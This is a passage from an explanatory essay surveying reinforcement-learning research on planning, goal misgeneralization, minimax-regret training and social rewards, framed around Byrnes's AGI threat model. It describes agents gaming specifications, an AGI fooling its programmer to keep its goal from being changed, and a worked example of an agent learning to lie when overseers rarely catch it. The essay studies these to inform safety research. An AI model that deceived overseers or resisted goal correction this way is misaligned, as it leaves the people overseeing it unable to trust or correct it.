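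Accurate predictions of this kind required favourable conditions. Brown and Young knew the list of features in advance and could assume that an object's value was the sum of the values of its colour and shape. They had hundreds of agents with the same network design and algorithm to fit the method to, though each came from a single training run. The developers of the first brain-like AGI would have no such list for concepts like honesty or a supervisor's approval, and no earlier systems of the same kind to observe. They could fit a similarity table to smaller, related systems and hope that it applied to the AGI. The disagreement about colour and shape is a reason for caution, because findings from one maze agent did not carry over even to another small agent in a different maze.

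## Studies of what trained agents plan and represent

An AGI could trick its programmer, as in Byrnes's cancer example, only if it had a planner that can foresee the effects of actions it has never tried and a learned value that steers the planner. Researchers have looked for both in trained agents by removing parts of an agent to see what it loses, comparing its predictions with what happens, and reading and editing the numbers inside its networks.

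### What MuZero gains from planning

MuZero uses search to produce the actor's training targets, to choose the moves that become training data, and to choose moves after training. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by building versions of MuZero that lacked one or more of them. They tested the versions on two Atari games, the toy maze game Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9-by-9 Go, and three tasks with simulated bodies. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the complete MuZero gets 100%.

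| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

MuZero benefits from search mostly during training. By the end of training, the actor has learned much of what search would have found, and turning search off lowers performance only a little in most tasks. Search after training helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent controls a swinging robot arm. In the other tasks, MuZero behaves more like DreamerV3, which acts without any planning, than one would expect from its design.

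The search doesn't need to be deep either. Hamrick and colleagues limited the search tree to two steps during training, and the agents still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. When fully trained agents were given up to 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the normal level. The researchers suspect that errors in the model build up over long imagined sequences.

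These results may reflect the tasks as much as the agent. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments do not really test careful reasoning, including some that seem to need it. Byrnes's argument concerns projects such as founding a company, where very few sequences of actions succeed, and a task that an agent can learn with a two-step search is a poor substitute for such a project.

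### Plans that MuZero has never tried

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how wrong MuZero's model is about ways of playing that differ from those in its training games. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions from a real state, they defined the model's error as

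error = | (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁) |,

where the r's are the rewards the actions really bring, the u's are the rewards the model predicts, and γ is the discount. Suppose that the discount is 0.9 and three actions bring rewards of 0, 0 and 1, but the model predicts 0, 0 and 0.4. The sequence is really worth 0.81, the model puts it at 0.324, and the error is 0.486.

The error was close to zero for short action sequences chosen by MuZero's own policy, but it grew with the length of the sequence, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covers. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data. He et al. then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other games, by how likely MuZero was to choose it. The error was larger for less likely sequences.

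They also used models from early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents had later. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the early models made large errors. This limits what search can discover, because an agent whose model cannot recognise a better policy will not find it by searching longer. (The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the sequences were too short for the policies to earn different rewards.)

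He and colleagues next tested how well MuZero could plan with such a model. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the critic's estimates with random play inside the model. They compared the usual search, guided by the actor's probabilities, with a "free search" that treats all actions as equally likely. Free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search did better than the actor alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than when planning with the true rules of the game. In Breakout, guided search never beat the actor alone.

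The critic has a similar weakness. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the actor. Performance fell sharply, even when they also replaced the model with a perfect simulator, leaving the critic as the only learned part in use. In Sokoban, choosing whichever of the five actions led to the highest value worked much worse than following the actor. They attribute this to the critic making larger errors about actions the actor would rarely take.

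Such errors can mislead a planner. Suppose an agent has five possible actions, and its actor chooses one of them with probability 0.92 and each of the others with probability 0.02. The favoured action is worth 0.8, and the critic estimates it correctly. The others are worth only 0.3, but the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 0.6 too high or 0.6 too low. A planner that tries all five and takes the highest estimate will avoid a bad action only if all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16. The other 15 times, it picks an action whose value the critic has overestimated.

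MuZero's own search mostly avoids this, because its bonus for untried actions depends on the actor's probability. After 50 simulations of the favoured action, that action has a score of

0.8 + 1.25 × 0.92 × √50 / 51 ≈ 0.96,

while an untried action has a score of 0 + 1.25 × 0.02 × √50 ≈ 0.18. The search would need over a thousand simulations before it tried any of the other four. He and colleagues confirmed the protective effect in Cart Pole, where the actor's guidance kept the search closer to familiar actions and made the model's errors smaller.

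The same guidance stops MuZero from considering unfamiliar plans, including good ones. An action truly worth 1 would also go untried for the first thousand simulations if the actor gave it a probability of 0.02. MuZero is therefore a weak stand-in for an inventive planner. If it failed to find a harmful plan it had never carried out, such as tricking a programmer, that might be because its search never included the plan. An agent with a more accurate model would have less need to restrict its search in this way.

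He and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to agents whose models have additional training signals. Hamrick and colleagues tested one such signal by training a MuZero agent to also reconstruct its observations. The agent's model was slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

### New levels and new tasks

An agent that plans poorly in the games above could still transfer well to new situations if it has learned a good enough model. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested it on new levels. They compared it with a model-free agent built from the same code that used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible.

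| Agent | Mean score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model but does not plan with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also reconstructs images | 0.57 |
| MuZero that also learns which frames follow from which | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its own future hidden states | 0.64 |

MuZero's lead over Q-learning came more from learning a model than from planning with it. The last three agents also trained on a signal that doesn't come from reward, and they did better still. These extra signals barely helped with 10 training levels but made a large difference with 100 or more.

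Anand and colleagues also trained a separate decoder to draw what MuZero's hidden state contained, without letting the decoder influence the agent. In the game Chaser, the hidden state contained the precise position of the agent's character at the present moment, but five steps into the imagined future the position was unclear. The version that also reconstructed images during training preserved the position. The broken vase missing from MuZero's model was a hypothetical consequence of value equivalence, but here a real model lost the player's position. Someone inspecting MuZero's imagined futures to find out what it intended would often find too little information in them.

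New tasks were much harder for agents than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained agents on either 10 or 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, then gave them new tasks with different reward functions.

| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero that also reconstructs images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks after those 10 | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
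| New tasks after those 45 | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

Additional training on the new tasks raised MuZero's success rates to 94.1% and 76.7%. The low rates before this training are not surprising, since an agent can't know what a new reward function rewards until it has received some of the reward. They also don't distinguish goal misgeneralization, such as an arm skilfully pushing an object it should have picked up, from other failures, such as an arm waving about at random.

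The Procgen scores have a similar limitation. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, PPO agents learned to run right, but the same generator produced the training and test levels, so the scores cannot distinguish an agent that runs right from one that wants the coin.

### Reading a plan out of a network

A model-free agent has no built-in search procedure, but its network could learn to plan. Most work on this question uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

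Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a Sokoban-playing agent with a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each of three layers, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move. It is trained to estimate future reward, but not to predict future states of the board or to compare plans. Even so, DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move, as though they used the time to plan.

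To find out what the network was computing, Bush and colleagues used probes. A probe is a small classifier, trained after the agent itself, that tries to predict some fact from the network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it runs. One set of probes predicted, for each square, in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto the square. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of weights wₖ and computes

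score of answer k = wₖ · g,

where g is the list of 32 activations for that square. It multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results, and picks the answer with the highest score. These probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board. With just 160 weights each, they were too simple to have worked out the solution themselves.

A successful probe proves that the information is in the network, but the network might not use it. An activation edit tests for this by changing the activations while the agent is playing. Bush and colleagues added the weights for the answer they wanted to the activations of a square:

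new g = g + wₖ.

Suppose g has two activations instead of 32 and equals (1, 1), and the probe's weights are (2, 0) for "up" and (0, 3) for "never". "Up" scores 2 and "never" scores 3, so the probe reads "never". Adding the weights for "up" to g changes it to (3, 1). "Up" now scores 6 and "never" still scores 3. If the agent then pushes the box up, the network was using the information that the probe reads.

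Bush and colleagues made 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either kind of route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They edited its activations to add "never" at squares on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels. Edits of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 4% to 34%.

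The probes also showed plans changing before the agent acted. In some levels, the network first marked out an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the plans became better predictions of its later actions.

### How far the planning goes

Levels designed around two routes make an edit easy to test, but they are simpler than the puzzles that require planning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried a more precise type of edit on 24,000 data points from hard levels. Editing the plan for a box changed the direction of the push as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level. Edits to the plan for the agent's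 own movements succeeded much less often, 7.1% and 20.7% of the time on the same two measures. A later study by the same group suggests that representations of the agent's own path matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

The agent planned box moves far ahead, and the probe correctly predicted at least 90% of them 50 steps before they happened. Though model-free, the agent had also learned from reward to accept a small penalty in exchange for more time to improve its plan. Its reward function subtracted 0.1 for every step, yet it often walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. Its plans also improved faster while it was circling than during other steps at the same stage of a level.

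When the researchers stopped editing partway through a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. An overseer who corrected an agent's plan this way would have to keep correcting it, because the process that produced the plan would still be there.

The evidence for a learned value was less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced the mechanism in enough detail to reach a different conclusion.

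The researchers found that some channels in the network's memory represent directions of movement. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The network's weights extend routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the values that 59 of these path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

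Taufeeque and colleagues argue that these numbers work somewhat like a value function, since they carry information about good outcomes back from the targets and about bad outcomes back from the obstacles. Temporal-difference learning similarly spread value back from the cheese to the corridor, but over many visits, whereas this network does it while choosing a move. Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a mesa-optimizer, the term *Risks From Learned Optimization* introduced for a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning.

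The researchers also found a difference between this learned value and the reward. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a route that is ten steps longer should be worth 1 point less, but the path channels don't represent length. The network tends to choose short routes only because they connect a box to a target after fewer rounds of extension. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The route that connects first is thus a small proxy for the route with the lowest total penalty. In normal levels the two are usually the same, and the difference does no harm.

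Whether this counts as a learned value that steers planning depends on how strictly one defines a value. The Sokoban network chooses between routes that all end with boxes on targets. Nobody has shown that it can compare different outcomes, as Byrnes's AGI does when it chooses between a world where its programmer has changed its goal and one where the programmer has been fooled. The evidence for foresight is much stronger, since probes, edits and analysis of the weights all support it, and the 2025 study found the same mechanisms in four more networks trained separately.

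These findings also make the distinction between model-free and model-based agents less clear. Turner restricted his argument about reward to the model-free setting, and Byrnes objected that AGI would plan. A model-free agent that plans falls between the two positions because it learned to plan from reward but doesn't choose its moves by searching for the highest predicted reward. Experimenters who use a model-free agent as a control to test whether a failure requires planning would also need to check that the agent hasn't learned to plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet, a standard image-processing network without DRC's repeated updates, although that agent played Sokoban too.

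### From plans to goals

The edits in Sokoban changed the agent's route but not its destination. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues redirected a maze-solving agent by editing its network's activations. If changing a few activations sends an agent somewhere else, they help determine where it is going, which is hard to explain if the agent has only a fixed habit of moving in one direction. But having a destination is not quite the same as having a goal. An agent might head for a square because it represents cheese there, or because cheese was usually on squares of that kind, and an edit to the destination could redirect it in both cases.

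Researchers have also probed AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, for chess concepts. Taufeeque and colleagues cite this work and a study of Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, as having found evidence of look-ahead and of high-level concepts that matter in chess. We can know that a network represents a concept without knowing whether the agent values what the concept describes. A chess program could represent its king's safety very accurately but value it only as a means to winning. Chess is also a poor place to look for a wrong goal, because the program's training and tests reward the same thing.

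### The test that is missing

A brief search found no experiment that separates the intended goal from a proxy goal in MuZero, DreamerV3 or their successors, as moving the coin did for PPO agents. So there is no direct evidence of which goals these agents learn when several fit the reward.

Existing studies suggest reasons why a planner might do better and why it might do worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that predicts the next state with one learned model and scores states with a learned model of reward. Better state predictions should make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if its reward model is biased, they could also make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, if the agent wrongly aims for the empty corner of a maze, a better model of the maze might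 raise how often it gets there from 60% to 95% of new mazes.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is more hopeful. It studies agents that propose targets for themselves and then plan how to reach them. Such an agent can "hallucinate" a target that doesn't exist or that it cannot reach. The paper proposes training an estimator of whether a target is feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible ones, and argues that this also reduces goal misgeneralization. The estimator should help when the wrong target is impossible to reach, like the keys in the inventory display that Koch and colleagues' agent sometimes tried to collect, but it would not help with the wall in CoinRun, which the agent can easily reach.

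A correct critic might not be enough either. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version of Koch and colleagues' work, notes that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true values. MuZero's search uses the critic's values at every move, but it might not correct such an actor. If the actor gave running right a probability of 0.92, as in the earlier calculation, 50 simulations might never include the jump towards the coin. The actor's guidance of the search, which protects MuZero from the critic's errors, would then also prevent the search from correcting the actor's own error.

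These arguments don't settle which effect would be stronger in a real agent. Byrnes's threat model involves a single system that both plans and has the wrong goals. The agents that have most clearly learned wrong goals have not been shown to plan, and nobody has tested whether the agents that most clearly plan are pursuing the intended goal or a proxy for it. Until someone tests an agent that plans with a learned model, anyone who uses these experiments to draw conclusions about the goals of a brain-like AGI has to assume that planning would not change the result.

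## Experiments with open-ended worlds and social rewards

The agents that learned to run right or to hoard keys each trained on a single small game that rewarded one visible event. A developing brain meets far more varied situations, and in Byrnes's account its reward function includes social drives that no game's reward has. Researchers have tried to make agents more brain-like in both respects. In a more varied world, a proxy goal might no longer earn the same reward as the intended one, and adding social drives to the reward might give an agent a reason to care about others.

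### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a 3D world in which a program generates the tasks. The program arranges tiles into a landscape and scatters movable objects in three colours and four shapes. It then builds a goal for each player from simple facts, such as one object being near another, or a player holding or seeing something. Up to two other players may be present, with goals of their own.

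A goal is a list of options, and each option is a list of facts that must hold at the same time. At every step,

reward = 1 if all the facts in at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the goal is "hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or stand on the orange floor". An agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it stands on the orange floor, but nothing for holding the purple sphere in an empty corner. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes of play, so an agent gets more reward by succeeding early.

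Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. The program therefore accepts a task for training only if the agent doesn't already score highly on it, the agent reliably beats a player that acts at random, and the random player does badly. As the agent improves, its training tasks become harder. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents this way, and each generation after the first started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a person could solve. It also played Capture the Flag and Hide and Seek, which the researchers had kept out of its training.

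In one test, the agent earned reward while it was not holding a sphere and the sphere was not touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, earning a little reward during each fall. This is a mild case of specification gaming. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which was closer to what the designers wanted. Further training replaced dropping with blocking only because blocking earned more reward, and it would have strengthened dropping if that had earned more.

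### An agent that experiments

The physics in XLand is always the same, but in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added rules that the agent has to discover. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent, called AdA, gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task, and it keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. Its weights stay fixed during a test, so it can store what it learns about the new rules only in that memory.

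AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. Like MuZero, it learns to predict rewards, values and its own action probabilities a few steps ahead, but it acts directly from its trained policy, without MuZero's search. Its scores improved with more attempts on over 80% of the test tasks. Typically, it tried different pairs of objects, found the pair that worked, and then collected that pair more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. It failed a task that required using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

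AdA is therefore closer than CoinRun's agents to a system that keeps learning while in use. But it still forgets everything at the end of each task, and during a task it learns how the world works rather than what goals to have.

### Why these agents reveal little about learned goals

Both XLand agents received an encoded description of their goal as part of their input, so they did not have to work it out. Training rewarded them for making the description come true, and the testers specified each new goal in the same way. In CoinRun, the reward was the only evidence of what the designers wanted, and the network's weights came to encode the wrong goal. Success in XLand shows that an agent can act on new combinations of familiar terms, but it is little evidence of which goal a network would learn if it had to infer one from reward. In Byrnes's account, the brain has to infer its goals from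 reward, because the cortex receives rewards but no description of its goals.

XLand agents did acquire one motive from reward, the tendency to follow the description of their goal. An experimenter could test this tendency by describing one goal and rewarding another. The 2021 agent doesn't observe its reward while it acts, so it couldn't notice the mismatch. AdA receives its previous reward as an input, so it could notice within a few attempts. Whether it then followed the description or the reward would show which it had learned to pursue.

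The 2021 agent is more informative about how values affect choices. Its network estimates how much reward the agent would earn by concentrating on each option in its goal. In one test, the agent was carrying a black pyramid to the orange floor when a yellow sphere came into view. The estimate for another option, putting the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. Learned values appear to have determined which of two outcomes the agent pursued, which the studies of Sokoban networks did not show. However, the designers had built this comparison into the network and supplied both outcomes.

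### Generated worlds and SIMA 2

XLand's landscapes are all made from the same building blocks. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind world model that generates a navigable world from a written prompt, at 24 frames per second. The world stays largely consistent for a few minutes, and a user can change the weather or add objects and characters by typing. To test whether agents could train in such worlds, the developers gave their game-playing agent SIMA goals to pursue in them.

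This could be useful for studying goals, since an experimenter might separate two features in a realistic scene just by describing the scene differently. But Genie 3 allows agents only a limited range of actions, models interactions between several agents poorly, and runs for only a few minutes, which is too short for the long plans that worry Byrnes. It also simulates the results of an agent's actions without any information about the agent's goal, so experimenters need another way to judge whether the agent succeeded.

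In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind used the company's language model, Gemini, to propose tasks in an unfamiliar game or a Genie 3 world and to score the agent's attempts. The agent improves by learning from its own scored experience. This setup resembles Silver and Sutton's proposal to use a neural network as the reward function, and it has the same weakness, because the agent learns to do what Gemini scores as success and those scores may be wrong.

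SIMA 2 is also a poor stand-in for brain-like AGI because it starts as a pretrained Gemini model. The SIMA Team trained it further on a mixture of Gemini's original data and gameplay, mostly recordings of people following instructions. As with Dreamer 4, considerate behaviour could come from the human data instead of the rewards. Both XLand agents, by contrast, learned from scratch by reinforcement learning, apart from copying earlier agents that had learned in the same way. The SIMA Team describe the first generation of from-scratch agents as brittle outside their training settings and credit internet-scale pretraining with the later improvement. If other developers agree, the most capable agents in open-ended worlds will become less like the system Byrnes describes.

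### Does variety correct the goal?

Training an agent on a billion varied mazes will not correct its preference for the corner if the cheese is in the corner in nearly all of them. Correcting it requires levels in which pursuing the proxy goal, here reaching the corner, loses reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call these distinguishing levels and propose a way to find and use them without knowing the proxy goal in advance.

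Their method relies on regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's own. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax expected regret instead imagines an adversary that can choose any mix of levels, and looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when the adversary has made it as large as possible:

minimise over policies [ maximum over mixes of levels ( expected regret ) ].

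Suppose there are only two environments, one with the cheese in the corner and one with the cheese elsewhere, and the first makes up 99% of training. The best possible return in each is 1.

| Policy | Return with cheese in corner | Return with cheese elsewhere | Average return in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese, a little clumsily | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
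| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Training never finds a perfect policy, so we assume it stops at any policy within 0.02 of the best value of its objective. All three policies qualify under average return, and the one that goes to the corner ranks above the clumsy one. Only the two that go to the cheese qualify under minimax regret. If an agent goes to the corner, the adversary chooses only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the agent earns nothing until it learns to look for cheese.

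The proofs generalise this example. A policy that pursues the proxy goal can be perfect on ordinary levels, and if returns lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If a share α of the levels are distinguishing, its average loss is at most α, so training that tolerates an error of α or more may accept it. For minimax regret, Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the fact that some policy is optimal in every level, because the policy can see which level it is in. That policy has a regret of 0 whatever mix of levels the adversary picks, so a policy within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε under the worst mix. The adversary could also have picked the mix of levels that the agent meets after deployment, so the policy's regret there is at most ε too.

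An adversary that looks for the lowest return could keep choosing a maze that teaches the agent nothing. If a wall seals off the cheese, for example, every policy gets a return of 0. Regret in that maze is also 0 for every policy, so an adversary that looks for high regret has no reason to choose it.

### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with PPO agents in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of the keys and chests task. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tried leaving them out.

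The researchers compared ordinary training on random levels with two methods that approximate the adversary. One stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes new levels by slightly editing the stored ones. Both methods need an estimate of the highest possible return, for which the researchers used either the best return the agent had ever achieved in that level or the exact solution from a separate program.

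When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. (In CoinRun, 2% had been enough to help.) Every regret-based method succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The editing method combined with exact solutions did best, producing agents that pursued the intended goal in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

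The methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When the training mix contained none, the editing method could succeed only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Some agents that did well on average still failed to reach the cheese in some positions.

In keys and chests, the editing method without exact solutions did worse than ordinary training. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has only ever opened one. Ignoring the discount, its true regret is 2. The method estimates regret by comparing the agent's present result with its own best result, so the estimate is 0 and the adversary drops a level the agent could have learned from. The error is worst in levels with many keys and few chests, which matter most, because the agent rarely gets a high return in them by chance.

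A program can compute the exact solution to a maze but not to a task like founding a company, so developers of a brain-like AGI would have to rely on estimates, perhaps from another capable agent. The authors hope that more capable systems will also make better adversaries. Selecting levels by regret can at least run on a large scale. The Adaptive Agents Team used a version of it to choose AdA's training tasks, though their purpose was faster learning.

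The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in every level. Byrnes's fitness assistant earns reward for steps on a tracker, so any situation containing a paint shaker would have high regret until the assistant learned to use the shaker to add steps. Minimax regret would then train the agent to game the specification more thoroughly. It addresses goal misgeneralization, but the designers still have to write a correct reward.

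### Rewards that respond to thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes contrasts behaviourist rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour and its effects, with non-behaviourist ones, which also depend on what is going on inside the agent. Curiosity rewards are non-behaviourist, because whether something is new depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes argues that behaviourist rewards eventually lead to scheming, where the AI pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to behave very badly.

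As with his "ruthless-ifiers", the trouble is that a penalty applies only to the lies that overseers catch. Suppose a lie gains the agent 2 points and overseers subtract 10 if they catch it. If they catch 90% of lies, lying earns an average of 2 − 9 = −7 points, and the agent learns not to lie. If they catch only 1%, lying earns an average of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 points. An agent that learns to tell these situations apart will lie in the second one, and the reward will reinforce the lying. A reward function that could detect the intention to deceive would penalise lying in both situations.

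Byrnes thinks evolution faced the same difficulty and solved it for humans. He uses a spider to explain the mechanism. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that a spider is somewhere in the room. A value learned for the visible spider might carry over to the unseen one for a while, because the situations are similar. But if the unseen spider brings no penalty, the learner will gradually learn that closing its eyes is safe. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of −0.6 for the unseen spider shrinks to about −0.07 after 20 occasions without a penalty.

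The value would last if the resemblance could affect the reward itself. Byrnes proposes that learned predictors in the brain feed into its reward circuits, so thinking of a spider can produce a real penalty. If each such thought brings a reward of −0.5, the value of an unseen spider settles near −0.5 and stays there. He suggests that sympathy works the same way. A person feels bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, and feels a little pride just from imagining a friend's approval. These rewards are present when nobody is watching, which is when a behaviourist reward fails.

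Byrnes supports this with a thought experiment in which an all-powerful being asks him to press a button that will destroy a planet of happy aliens, in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. Nobody will ever know. He refuses, whereas an AI trained with a behaviourist reward would have learned that breaking rules is generally good when nobody sees it. Byrnes says that for him the act isn't really free of personal consequences.

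This shows that some people behave well unobserved, but thought-triggered reward is only one possible reason. Byrnes discusses another, which he calls under-sculpting. If an agent's values stop changing before they fit the reward closely, it may never learn to exploit gaps in the reward. A person who has always been honest might stay honest because they have never practised getting away with lies. The spider mechanism also works only if the predictor doesn't learn the difference between seen and unseen spiders; otherwise the penalty would fade along with the value. An agent that dislikes believing that others suffer can also reduce its discomfort by not finding out. Byrnes presents his account as working ideas and has not yet found the general principle that would make a reward function safe.

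### Agents that share another's needs

The nearest experiments to a sympathetic reward come from the researchers Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, gave PPO agents a simple body that has to keep its energy at a healthy level, which biologists call homeostasis. An agent's drive measures how far it is from that level, and

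reward = constant × (drive before the step − drive after it).

The first experiment imitates a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent has either high or low energy. High energy turns low with a probability of 10% per step, and the episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps.

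The drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so with a constant of 1 a hungry agent gains about 2.94 by eating. A well-fed Possessor that passes food away has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, which is an expected loss of 0.29 on that step. It can recover most of this by eating on the next step, but it gains nothing from passing the food. Yoshida and Man then coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own. With this coupling, feeding a hungry Partner gives the Possessor an immediate reward of 1.47, well above the expected loss of 0.29.

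They compared four versions, with 20 training runs each.

| Version | Possessor observes Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not Partner was hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when Partner was hungry |

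Knowing about the Partner's hunger therefore made no difference unless the hunger also affected the reward. This supports Byrnes's claim that an agent with no social reward won't come to care about others just by being around them. The result held in a world where both agents could move and an accident could leave either unable to feed itself. Helping might have benefited even a selfish agent there, since the helper could need rescuing later. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and nothing in the set-up ensured that the other would help in return.

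The coupled reward in these experiments is still behaviourist by Byrnes's definition, because the simulator reads the Partner's true energy, a fact about the world, and adds it to the Possessor's drive. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) comes closer to what Byrnes describes. A formula shared by all agents turns each agent's energy into a visible expression, a list of five numbers. The Possessor learns to decode its own expressions, using its own energy level as the correct answer, and then applies the same decoder to its Partner's. Its reward depends on the energy level it infers. Sharing emerged as the agents became better at decoding.

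Here the agent's reward does depend on something it has learned, as in the spider example. But the decoder only responds to an expression in front of it, so a Partner out of sight produces no sympathy. The Possessor could also earn the same reward without feeding the Partner if it found another way to change the Partner's expression, which would not work if the reward used the Partner's true energy.

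The 2024 experiments did not switch off the coupling after training, so they don't show whether the concern lasts without the reward. If the coupling were switched off and the weights stayed fixed, the agent would keep passing food, but only out of habit, because a PPO agent's actor doesn't use the reward to choose actions. If learning continued, passing food would bring a small loss and no gain, so it would probably fade. Yoshida and Man have therefore shown rewarded behaviour. Human sympathy might also fade if the brain stopped rewarding it, so a fairer test of Byrnes's idea would keep the reward function as it is and hide the Partner. An agent with the kind of sympathy he describes would still bring food.

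### Bounded needs and overlapping representations

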